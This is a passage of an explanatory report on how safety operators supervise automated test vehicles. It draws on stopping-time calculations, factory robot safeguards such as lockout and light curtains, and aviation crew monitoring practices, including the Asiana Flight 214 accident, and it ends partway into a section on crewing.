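| Speed | Hazard noticed 74 m ahead | 40 m ahead | 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 6.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 3.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 2.6 seconds | 0.9 seconds | Cannot stop in time |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 0.9 seconds | Cannot stop in time | Cannot stop in time |

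Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. At 45 mph even an operator with instant reactions would hit the child, because the car needs more than 22 metres to stop. At 25 mph a very alert operator might stop in time. Slippery roads also leave less time to react. If the tyres had only half as much grip, an operator travelling at 45 mph would have about 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard 74 metres ahead, instead of 2.6.

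Many combinations in the table would leave too little time even for someone with an average takeover time in a simulator, let alone for a programme's slowest operators.

The operator may also lose time waiting to see whether the car will brake. Suppose the car is heading towards a stationary lorry at 45 mph. A system that normally slows down at a gentle 3 metres per second squared would start braking about 67 metres away. If it doesn't, an operator who notices immediately has 2.2 seconds before having to brake fully. A system that normally brakes at 6 metres per second squared wouldn't start until 34 metres away, which leaves the operator just over half a second. A developer can therefore make a system easier to supervise by having it brake earlier, even if it fails just as often.

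The formula doesn't cover steering failures, which can leave even less time. A car that is half a metre from the oncoming lane and drifts towards it at half a metre per second enters it in one second.

Zenzic suggests deliberately introducing steering faults on a closed track to measure how quickly drivers correct them. If the results suggest that, on some stretch of the route, a driver wouldn't always correct an error before the car entered the path of oncoming traffic, the company running the test can't rely on the driver to prevent a collision there. It could leave that stretch out of the route, have the driver steer by hand there, or keep oncoming vehicles away.

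### Estimating the miss rate

The miss rate is the number of failures that operators missed or mishandled, divided by the number that required them to intervene. It is hard to measure because, unlike an intervention, a missed failure may leave no record unless it causes harm.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers 14,292 km of training in Las Vegas, during which a remote driver drove the car with a safety driver on board. The safety drivers corrected the remote drivers' errors 183 times, about once every 78 km. This count includes only cases in which the safety driver took over appropriately, so it doesn't measure how often safety drivers failed to step in when needed.

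Data published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, come closer. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, along with 65,000 driverless miles. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and ran the same software version for a few seconds. If the car's simulated path crossed another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the car and the other road user still touched, Waymo counted a contact and estimated its severity.

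The simulations predicted 29 contacts that operators had apparently prevented, or about one per 210,000 miles. Five of these were among the eight most severe events in the data, in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to. The cars were also in 18 actual contacts, 17 of them with an operator on board.

In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, and in eight of those the car was standing still. Few operators could have prevented that, and most of these contacts probably weren't failures of the automated system. Dividing the 17 actual contacts by the total of 46 gives 37 percent, but that isn't the share of failures that operators missed. The data also leave out failures that an operator missed but that led to no contact.

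In the simulations, more than 99.9 percent of all the takeovers would have led to no contact without the operator's intervention, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of danger prevented. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that each modelled road user responded in only one way. A real driver might have been slower or looking elsewhere.

Staged failures avoid the problem of hidden misses because the engineers know when each one happens, but a programme may need a great many of them. If operators catch 59 staged failures in a row, the company can be 95 percent confident that their miss rate in those conditions is below 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, they would have to catch about 3,000 in a row. Zenzic warns that small research trials are unlikely to gather enough data for statistically significant conclusions. Operators on a test track also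 expect trouble, so they will probably do better there than after a month of uneventful driving.

Test results also depend on which cases are chosen. In *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025), drivers could regain control in 22 of 50 simulated cases. Easier cases would have given a higher share, and neither figure would show how often operators fail on a normal route.

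A more practical approach is to measure inattention and slow responses separately, then combine them:

miss rate = share of time inattentive + (share of time attentive × chance that an attentive operator responds too late or wrongly)

Suppose an operator is too inattentive to respond 3 percent of the time and, when attentive, responds too late or wrongly to 2 percent of failures. The miss rate is then about 4.9 percent. The first figure could come from vehicle recordings and the second from staged failures. This calculation assumes that an inattentive operator misses every failure and that failures are equally likely at any moment. If failures are more common on quiet roads, where attention is lower, the true rate will be higher.

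Attention is hard to measure. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues had seven people act as safety drivers for 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded which way their heads were turned, and the researchers compared this with the positions of nearby pedestrians and vehicles. They classified attention at a busy junction as low on 10 of the laps, and observed that it fell as people became used to the technology. But a driver can face a pedestrian while looking at or thinking about something else. The method also sorted the laps into two groups by comparing them with one another, so "low" doesn't necessarily mean too low to catch a failure.

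These difficulties help explain why few companies publish a miss rate. A published figure of 5 percent would also be hard to defend after a crash, even if the company ran a more careful programme than its competitors. A reviewer can still ask for an estimate, its range of uncertainty, and the evidence behind it.

### When new software reopens the argument

A software update can change how often the vehicle fails, how it fails and what its operators expect, so evidence from the old version may no longer apply. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that statistical methods for road testing often assume a constant chance of failure per mile. This assumption suits a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions better than a prototype with frequent updates. The paper suggests that the assumption could still hold if separate safety systems keep the whole vehicle's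 failure rate low and steady while the machine-learning parts change. Even then, operators may become less attentive as the driving gets smoother.

Zenzic recommends that a trial team check whether any change to its hardware, software, data or working procedures could affect safety. If it could, the team should assess the impact, get approval, update the safety case and monitor the results. The team only needs to record a change that doesn't affect safety, such as a new colour scheme for engineers' charts.

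The team should reassess its argument that operators can supervise the vehicle safely if an update changes when the vehicle brakes, how it steers, which failures trigger a warning or how the operator takes control. It should do the same if the vehicle moves to faster or narrower roads, or if failures become noticeably rarer. Large improvements need particular attention because failures may become rare enough that operators are much less reliable at catching them.

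A company also has to drive new software many miles before its failure rate is clear. If a version drives 3,000 miles without a dangerous failure, the company can be 95 percent confident that such failures happen less than once per 1,000 miles. Showing that they happen less than once per 100,000 miles would take 300,000 failure-free miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never drive that far on one version, so it would be unwise to relax supervision just because the latest version seems to drive well.

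## Machine safeguards from factories

A company that can't be sure its operators will catch every failure can still reduce the number they need to catch and the harm caused by those they miss. Factories have done this with dangerous machines for decades, using methods that depend as little as possible on someone watching.

### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*, in order of general effectiveness.

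| Level | Around a factory robot | In road testing |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Redesign the job so that nobody has to enter the robot's reach | Test in simulation or on a closed track, away from the public |
| Substitution: use something less dangerous | A slower or weaker robot | Lower speeds, simpler routes |
| Engineering controls: guard against the hazard physically or automatically | Fences, interlocks, light curtains | Independent emergency braking, a speed limiter |
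| Administrative controls: tell people what to do | Training, signs, entry procedures | Safety operators, phone rules, shift limits |
| Personal protective equipment | Hard hats, gloves | Seat belts for the crew, nothing for a pedestrian |

A safety operator is an administrative control, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, because the protection depends on a person following a procedure. A speed limit in the operators' handbook is also an administrative control, but a speed limiter that the driving software can't override is an engineering control.

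Human watchfulness ranks low because it has to work every time, including late in a shift when production is behind, while a fence works even if nobody is paying attention. The ranking is only a general guide. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, notes that protective gear can be the best choice for some hazards, such as heat.

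### A death in a robot cell

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the Ajin car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started while she was inside, and a robot arm struck and killed her.

A procedure called *lockout/tagout* should have prevented this. Before entering, workers cut the machine's power and release any stored energy, such as compressed air. Each worker then puts a personal padlock and name tag on the power switch, so nobody can restart the machine until everyone is out.

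Ajin had written such a procedure but didn't enforce it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out the machines at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing. On two other occasions, supervisors did the same themselves. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation, and the court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. A judge later upheld most of OSHA's separate citations, according to the agency's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), in which an official blamed shortcuts taken to keep up production.

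*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths, at least 24 of them during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 cases where the records described the maintenance, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The count probably misses some deaths because Layne searched short written accounts for keywords, and it doesn't measure the risk per robot. These deaths show why stopping a machine isn't enough if it can start again.

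### How the main devices work

An *interlocked guard* is a gate or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. It protects people who walk in while the robot is running. Workers can defeat the switch by attaching a spare actuator, the part normally mounted on the gate, so that the gate always registers as closed. An interlock also gives little protection to someone already inside if a colleague shuts the gate and restarts the robot, so lockout is still necessary.

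A *light curtain* stops the machine when something breaks one of its beams. Laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats do the same job over an area of floor. Because there is no gate to open, they suit places where workers often load parts by hand. They must be far enough from the robot to give it time to stop:

minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through the beams

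Designers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the curtain and robot together take half a second to stop the motion, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping time, so OSHA advises employers to check stopping performance and safety distances after installation.

Presence sensors can miss someone who has already passed the beams, and widely spaced beams may miss a hand. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The study recommends guards, and sensors that can detect individual limbs.

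An *emergency stop* is a button that anyone can press when other safeguards fail. It helps only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach the button, and even a stack of boxes may block the way. Factories therefore use emergency stops as a backup to guards. In a test car, the safety operator's brake pedal also depends on someone noticing the danger in time, but it may be the main safeguard.

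Lockout can't protect someone whose job requires the power to be on, such as a programmer teaching a robot a new path from inside the fence. For this work, the robot runs in a manual mode that limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. At that limit, it moves 12.5 centimetres in half a second, while an arm running at 2 metres per second would move a metre.

The programmer also holds a *three-position enabling switch*. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position, and it stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard. The switch manufacturer IDEC explains that both actions must stop the robot because nobody can predict which one a startled person will take. Tests have shown both reactions, according to an older US robot standard quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. A worker can defeat the switch by taping or clamping it in the middle position.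 The switch also gives no protection if the person holding it doesn't notice the danger. Railways try to address this weakness with vigilance devices.

Some robots share their workspace with people. With *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track how close a person is, and the robot slows as they approach and stops before they can touch it. With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people but moves gently enough not to injure them. A sharp tool or a new workpiece can make the same movement dangerous, and someone may raise the speed limit to get more work done. OSHA suggests using a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed them since the last inspection.

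### Why people bypass safeguards

Bypassing machine safeguards is common, according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). On average, the 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety professionals, estimated that 10 percent of machines in their companies had permanently defeated safeguards, and that another 17 percent had safeguards that workers defeated only for certain tasks. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom may have answered because the subject already worried them, so the true share could be quite different.

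Sixty-three percent of respondents said people bypassed safeguards most often during troubleshooting and fault clearance, when they need to see the machine move. About 45 percent said movable guards were frequently or permanently defeated, but only 15 percent said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Just over half of respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware of the bypassing. Where managers tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Respondents from these workplaces were also twice as likely to report that bypassing had caused an accident. Company size may explain part of this, since tolerance and bypassing were both more common in small firms.

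ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for safety-related machine controls, now requires designers to minimise the motive for defeating a safeguard, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). Test engineers can also have such motives. At Uber, they delayed emergency braking because they expected false alarms, so reducing the false alarms would have removed the reason for the delay.

### Independence and reliability

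A protective function should be independent of the control system it protects against, because otherwise one fault can disable both. If the program that moves a robot also decides whether the gate is open, a software error could start the robot while someone is inside the gate. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the standard requires them to guard against it.

Suppose a car's driving system misses one hazard in 1,000 and a backup brake misses one in 20. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same hazard one time in 20,000. But if half of the driving system's misses occur in fog that also blinds the backup, both miss about one in 1,900. Separate sensors and software therefore improve safety most when they fail in different conditions from the main system.

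Uber's own emergency braking relied on the same predictions as the rest of its driving software, so mistakes in predicting where Herzberg would go delayed both. A human operator has the advantage of not sharing the software's errors. But operators tend to watch less closely as they come to trust the system, so they aren't fully independent of it.

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e. The required level depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be without the function. Each level limits how often dangerous failures can occur, meaning faults that stop the function from working when needed. The limits below are converted from IDEC's hourly rates.

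| Performance level | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10 million to 100 million |

Robot enabling switches typically need level d. The higher levels require reliable parts and also depend on how the system detects and withstands faults. For example, a gate might have two switches and a controller that stops the robot if their signals differ.

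If a brake just met level d and a technician checked it before each ten-hour shift, it would on average have about a five-in-a-million chance of being broken when needed. An operator who misses 5 percent of failures is 10,000 times as likely to fail when needed.

But this comparison is too favourable to emergency braking, because the performance level doesn't measure whether the system can recognise a pedestrian in the dark. A light curtain only has to detect a blocked beam, while emergency braking has to interpret a street and can miss someone even when every part is working. According to DGUV, the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A test company would need separate evidence of how often its backup detects real hazards.

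### The new robot rules

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, changed substantially in February 2025. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions for the robot itself, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also incorporates the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people and adds cybersecurity requirements. The part on robot cells and applications grew from 72 to 223 pages, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. A matching US standard followed in October 2025.

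The revised ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. A manufacturer who follows it can therefore presume that its robots meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European text, published by Slovakia's standards office, ÚNMS SR, as *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), calls the standard "one voluntary means" of meeting the current directive. A manufacturer can use another method but has to show that it is safe enough. The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026), however, describes the standard as becoming mandatory when a new EU regulation takes over, expected around 2027.

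The part of the standard that covers robots doesn't apply to robots made before it was published, according to the Estonian standards body EVS. Many factories will therefore have older designs for years.

### What carries over to the road

Accident studies from Sweden and Japan, cited by OSHA, found that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal production. A prototype car is being tested on every trip. During testing, a factory would run a robot in its slow manual mode, but even a car limited to 25 mph moves about 45 times as fast as that mode allows.

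Road testing can't be that slow, but it can follow the same order of precautions. After closed-track tests, a company can start on a few quiet streets at low speed, and add faster roads or harder junctions only when it has evidence that operators can catch the failures there. It can exclude streets outside schools at the end of the school day. The vehicle should enforce these limits itself, since an operator may not notice that the software has turned off the approved route.

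Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Test crews should use an equivalent of lockout for stationary cars, disabling the drive before a technician steps in front to wipe a sensor, so that the car can't drive off once the sensor is clean.

The factory approach has two serious limits on public roads. A company can't fence off the public, and the people at risk haven't had its training or agreed to take part. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a test car travelling at 45 mph brakes as hard as it can, and a driver 20 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 30 mph. If the test car slows at 3 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind can stop in time.

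A false alarm that stops production in a factory for a minute could cause a crash on the road. Speed and separation monitoring is a better model for cars than the light curtain, because a car can slow down gently when detection is uncertain and brake hard only when a collision is imminent.

The main argument against leaving a car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking on during tests is that it may brake hard for no reason or conflict with the driving system. Engineers can reduce both risks without switching it off by measuring false alarms on a closed track and letting the emergency system add braking that the driving system cannot cancel. They should still record every activation as a possible failure of the driving system, or the emergency braking could make that system look safer than it is.

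Under ISO 13849-1, a mode switch that turns safety functions on or off is itself a safety function. By the same reasoning, a control that disables emergency braking whenever automated driving begins needs as much scrutiny as the brakes. If a company has to disable the factory-installed emergency braking, for example because two radars interfere, it should fit an independent replacement and show that it works at least as well before the car returns to public roads.

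## Monitoring and crew practices from aviation

Airlines can't fence off the ground or stop an aircraft in mid-air, so they still depend heavily on people noticing trouble in time. Over the past 50 years they have made monitoring a defined job, with set phrases, limits and duties.

### One pilot flies and the other monitors

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed in a burned-out landing-gear light that they didn't notice the airliner slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. As Casner and Schooler recount in *Vigilance impossible* (2015), airlines responded by redefining the two pilots' roles. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft, and the *pilot monitoring* watches for problems.

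The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped that name in *AC 120-71A* (2003) because it didn't describe what the second pilot is there to do. Under the FAA's current guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), one pilot should be flying and one monitoring at all times. The pilot flying stays engaged even when the autopilot is on. Before doing anything distracting, that pilot hands over control aloud, the other accepts aloud, and they briefly review what the aircraft is doing.

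A *callout* is a short standard phrase that a pilot says when the aircraft reaches a certain point or strays from its intended path. For example, if an aircraft is too high as it descends towards the runway, the monitoring pilot says "one dot high", referring to a mark on the instrument, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two callouts in a row, the airline's procedure may tell the monitoring pilot to say "I have control, going around", take over and climb away for another attempt. Because the limit is set in advance, a junior pilot doesn't have to decide in the moment whether an error is serious enough to overrule a captain.

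Pilots also have to check what the automation is doing. An autopilot has several *modes*, and a small display shows which are active. One mode might hold a rate of descent, while another holds a speed. The FAA suggests routines in which a pilot says each mode change aloud, checks it on the display and then watches how the aircraft responds.

The FAA introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule in 1981 after a series of accidents in which unnecessary conversations and activities distracted crews, according to SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck*. The rule, published in the eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties*, covers taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. In these phases, pilots may not eat, chat or read anything unrelated to the flight, and airlines may not require crews to fill in payroll forms or order galley supplies. Pilots may not use personal phones or laptops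 at the controls at any point in the flight, except for certain operational, safety and work purposes under FAA-approved procedures.

Even a well-meant procedure can interfere with monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, just when new altitude instructions were likely. The announcement distracted one of the pilots, so the airline dropped the requirement.

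### Errors that nobody challenged

Crnew members did not monitor reliably even when monitoring was a defined part of their job. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to catch a colleague's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the uncaught error as a cause of the accident.

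Crews failed to challenge 28 of 51 poor tactical decisions, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach. The NTSB suggested that these are hard to challenge because there is no distinct moment to speak up, and a first officer may keep waiting, hoping the captain will act. A safety operator has a similar problem when a car hasn't started braking yet.

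The study covers only accidents, so it can't show how often monitoring works. The investigators also couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Clearer displays might help a pilot who missed the error, while a pilot who kept quiet may need practice contradicting a captain.

### What monitoring pilots think about

Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler studied monitoring by asking airline pilots what was on their minds. For *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 Boeing 747 pilots flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight or something unrelated, such as dinner. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time when the flight was going to plan, and 7 percent when it wasn't.

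Pilots using more automation thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as the automation's designers hope. Their minds wandered about as often as those of pilots using less automation. The comparison is weak because pilots chose their own level of automation and only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using less.

In *Vigilance impossible*, 16 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours acted as pilot monitoring. During descents of about 16 minutes, they had to make a callout for each altitude that air traffic control assigned. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made every callout. They made 82 percent of the callouts when they were only monitoring and 42 percent when they were talking or using the equipment.

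The pilots' performance did not decline during a descent. Other duties interrupted them every few minutes, so they rarely had the long, unbroken watch that produces a vigilance decrement in the laboratory. However, the interruptions also caused misses.

The pilots' role also affected how much their minds wandered. The same pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41 percent of the time when monitoring and 21 percent when flying, although both roles consisted largely of watching the automation when it was at its highest level. When they were monitoring, it made no significant difference whether the other pilot used automation or flew by hand. Feeling responsible for the aircraft may keep people's minds on it better than being told to watch someone else fly it.

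Pilots seemed to have some control over when their minds wandered. In one phase of the descent, which had natural gaps between instructions, 32 of the 38 unrelated thoughts pilots reported came during the gaps, with no apparent harm to callouts. In another phase, which had few gaps, pilots made 91 percent of the callouts that preceded a report of thinking about the flight, but only 68 percent of those that preceded a report of thinking about something else.

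The word "impossible" in the title is too strong for the data. The pilots made three-quarters of their callouts, and an aircraft may level off correctly even without a callout. The other pilot in the cockpit was working with the experimenters and volunteered no help, though a real colleague might have. But the pilots missed the other quarter even though they were very experienced, had been formally assigned the task, and were being watched.

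### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, three pilots were in the cockpit when an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes.

According to Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014), the pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flying hours who was still training on the 777. The monitoring pilot was his instructor, who was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer was observing from a third seat.

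The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode to descend faster. But he had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the autopilot began a climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to HOLD mode, in which it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed. The pilot believed that the autothrottle would always maintain speed. He didn't announce the mode changes he had made, and none of the three pilots noticed the word HOLD on the display.

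The times and speeds below are early investigation data from AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* and differ slightly from the final figures. The target speed was 137 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed | In the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1,600 feet | Not given | Pilot flying disconnects the autopilot; autothrottle soon stops controlling speed |
| 54 | 1,000 feet | 149 knots | Around this time, the observer calls "sink rate" three times |
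| 34 | 500 feet | 134 knots | Engines still idling; nobody makes the 500-foot callout |
| 16 | 200 feet | 118 knots | Around this time, the monitoring pilot says "It's low" |
| 8 | About 100 feet | 112 knots | Monitoring pilot adds power |
| 3 | About 40 feet | 103 knots | Stall warning; monitoring pilot calls "go around" |

Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at 500 feet because the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending too fast. Its airspeed was close to the target at that moment, but only because the aircraft was slowing past it.

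Some of the crew's callouts were more useful than others. "Sink rate" identified the problem, and the pilots slowed the descent, though the observer thought they were slow to respond. "It's low" could have meant the speed or the height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

Pilots in the same cockpit do not miss problems independently of one another. If they did, and each had a one-in-four chance of missing a problem, all three would miss it only once in 64 times. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, which can affect a whole crew at once. Interviews with other Asiana pilots and instructors found similar misunderstandings of the autothrottle, so a different colleague might not have corrected this one. A second person helps most when they have a separate task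 and know things the first person may not.

The accident also fits Bainbridge's warning about lost skill. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the crash, notes that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and that pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. Outside a simulator, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach without electronic glidepath guidance.

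### Training crews to speak up

*Crew resource management* (CRM) is training in how to use all the people, equipment and information available to a crew. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979, after several accidents in which captains ignored their colleagues or colleagues hesitated to correct them. Crews practise, often in a simulator, briefing each other, dividing work, questioning decisions and accepting questions about their own.

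Researchers usually evaluate CRM by whether trainees like it, learn from it and behave differently afterwards, and by whether the organisation becomes safer, though the evidence on safety is the weakest.

In *Team training in the skies*, Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training in aviation. They found that trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as intended, but concluded that nobody could yet determine its true impact. A later review of 28 accounts, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), included medicine, shipping and other industries. It found mixed effects on learning and behaviour, and could not establish whether safety had improved.

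*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. O'Connor, Jones and McCauley (2012) evaluated the US Navy's CRM programme and found that aviators were positive about CRM and generally knew its principles, but accident records from 1997 to 2007 gave no good evidence that the programme had affected the accident rate.

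CRM may still prevent accidents, but accidents are too rare to settle the question easily. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 169 accidents at the largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995 and found about 15, or roughly one a year, in which pilots hadn't applied CRM principles correctly. If training halved that rate in an airline industry of the same size, there would be on average about six such accidents in the five years before training and three in the five years after, a difference that chance could easily produce. Aircraft, airports and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, which makes the effect of CRM harder to isolate.

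A test company would have even fewer serious crashes to count. It could instead check whether trained crews speak up sooner during staged failures, though that wouldn't prove they crash less often.

### Finding problems before an accident

A crew can work well together and still follow a bad procedure. Airlines look for such problems through a *safety management system*, which has four components.

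| Component | At an airline | In a test programme |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Names the executive who answers for safety; sets out how the airline will treat staff who report errors | Gives someone the authority to stop testing |
| Safety risk management | Identifies hazards and decides how to control them, especially before a change | Assesses the risks of having one operator instead of two before changing the crew |
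| Safety assurance | Uses reports, audits and flight data to check that the controls work | Checks whether operators follow the phone rules, and whether late interventions are increasing |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and tells them what the airline has learned | Tells operators what changed because of their reports |

The components depend on each other. For example, a company that requires operators to take a break every two hours also needs to check whether they do. If they regularly skip breaks to finish a route, the company has to change the schedule as well as repeat the rule.

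Confidential reporting reveals errors that caused no damage. In the United States, pilots can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before anyone else uses the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which representatives of the company, the regulator and usually the pilots' union review reports together. Pilots have reported, for instance, being too busy with paperwork or programming the flight computer to catch a colleague's error in time.

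*Flight-data review* finds events that pilots didn't notice or didn't report. Software searches the recordings of ordinary flights for times when crews exceeded limits, such as by descending too fast near the ground. Some airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit during normal flights. The FAA says that accident records, pilots' reports, flight data and these observations have all shown that pilots can become confused about autopilot modes.

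These methods can detect *drift*, a gradual move away from safe practice that seems harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet. The NTSB cited industry statistics showing that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to landing. These landings are nearly always safe, and each one might make the next crew more willing to carry on. Managers can see the habit in flight data long before it causes a crash, and reports or interviews can help explain it.

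A flight recorder can capture a late correction but not whether the pilot was daydreaming. People report only what they notice and feel safe admitting, so an increase in reports may mean that staff trust the reporting system more, not that flying has become more dangerous.

### What test vehicles can borrow

Test programmes can copy the sterile cockpit rule almost directly by treating all automated driving on public roads as a critical phase. The rule's limits on what an employer can ask of the crew matter as much as its ban on chatting. Such a rule would have barred Uber from asking a lone operator to enter notes while the car was moving.

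Standard phrases also transfer well to vehicles. An operator can say aloud when the system switches on or off, and a second crew member, if there is one, can check the display. Someone taking over the seat can get a short briefing on recent faults. "Cyclist right, not slowing" is a better warning than "careful" because it is more specific, just as "sink rate" was better than "It's low".

The two-challenge rule doesn't transfer to driving because two unanswered challenges might take roughly four seconds, and a car at 45 mph covers about 80 metres in that time. The Asiana crew had 34 seconds after passing 500 feet, but an attentive operator at Tempe would have had only 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. A safety operator must therefore be free to take over without consulting anyone.

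A test programme can instead set the limits for intervention before the drive. For example, the operator could take over whenever the car hasn't slowed by the point where it normally starts braking for a stationary lorry. This removes some of the uncertainty that makes it hard to challenge a failure to act, though it will also cause some unnecessary takeovers.

Other protections in aviation are harder to reproduce. Air traffic control normally keeps airliners far apart, while a pedestrian may be standing a metre from a car's path. Pilots also need licences and training for the particular aircraft they fly. Although the trainee captain on Flight 214 had nearly 10,000 hours of experience, Korean rules still required 20 flights and 60 hours with instructors on the 777. Uber's operators, by comparison, had three weeks of training. A software update can also change how a test car brakes, so a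 procedure based on its usual braking can go out of date.

The FAA advises pilots to stay involved by "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is on. A safety operator could similarly decide when they would brake and compare that with what the car does. Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds wandered less when they were flying, which is some reason to think this technique might help, but they didn't test it. It would be tiring to keep up in city traffic, which lacks the long cruise that airline pilots usually have between critical phases of flight.

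## Crewing the test vehicle, training operators and setting shifts

How well operators can keep watching depends partly on decisions the company makes in advance, such as how many people ride in the car, where they sit and how long they work.

Most published advice on crewing, training and shifts comes from two voluntary documents, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 guide and SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018), which covers prototype automated vehicles. The current edition of J3018, from December 2020, incorporates the consortium's advice, so agreement between the two documents adds little evidence that the advice is sound. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) covers operator fatigue in more detail and lists 20 countermeasures.

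### One operator or two

The consortium recommends two-person crews for early testing, which it defines as the stage when a company demonstrates a prototype in the environment where it will operate. Taken literally, this definition covers most testing on public roads.

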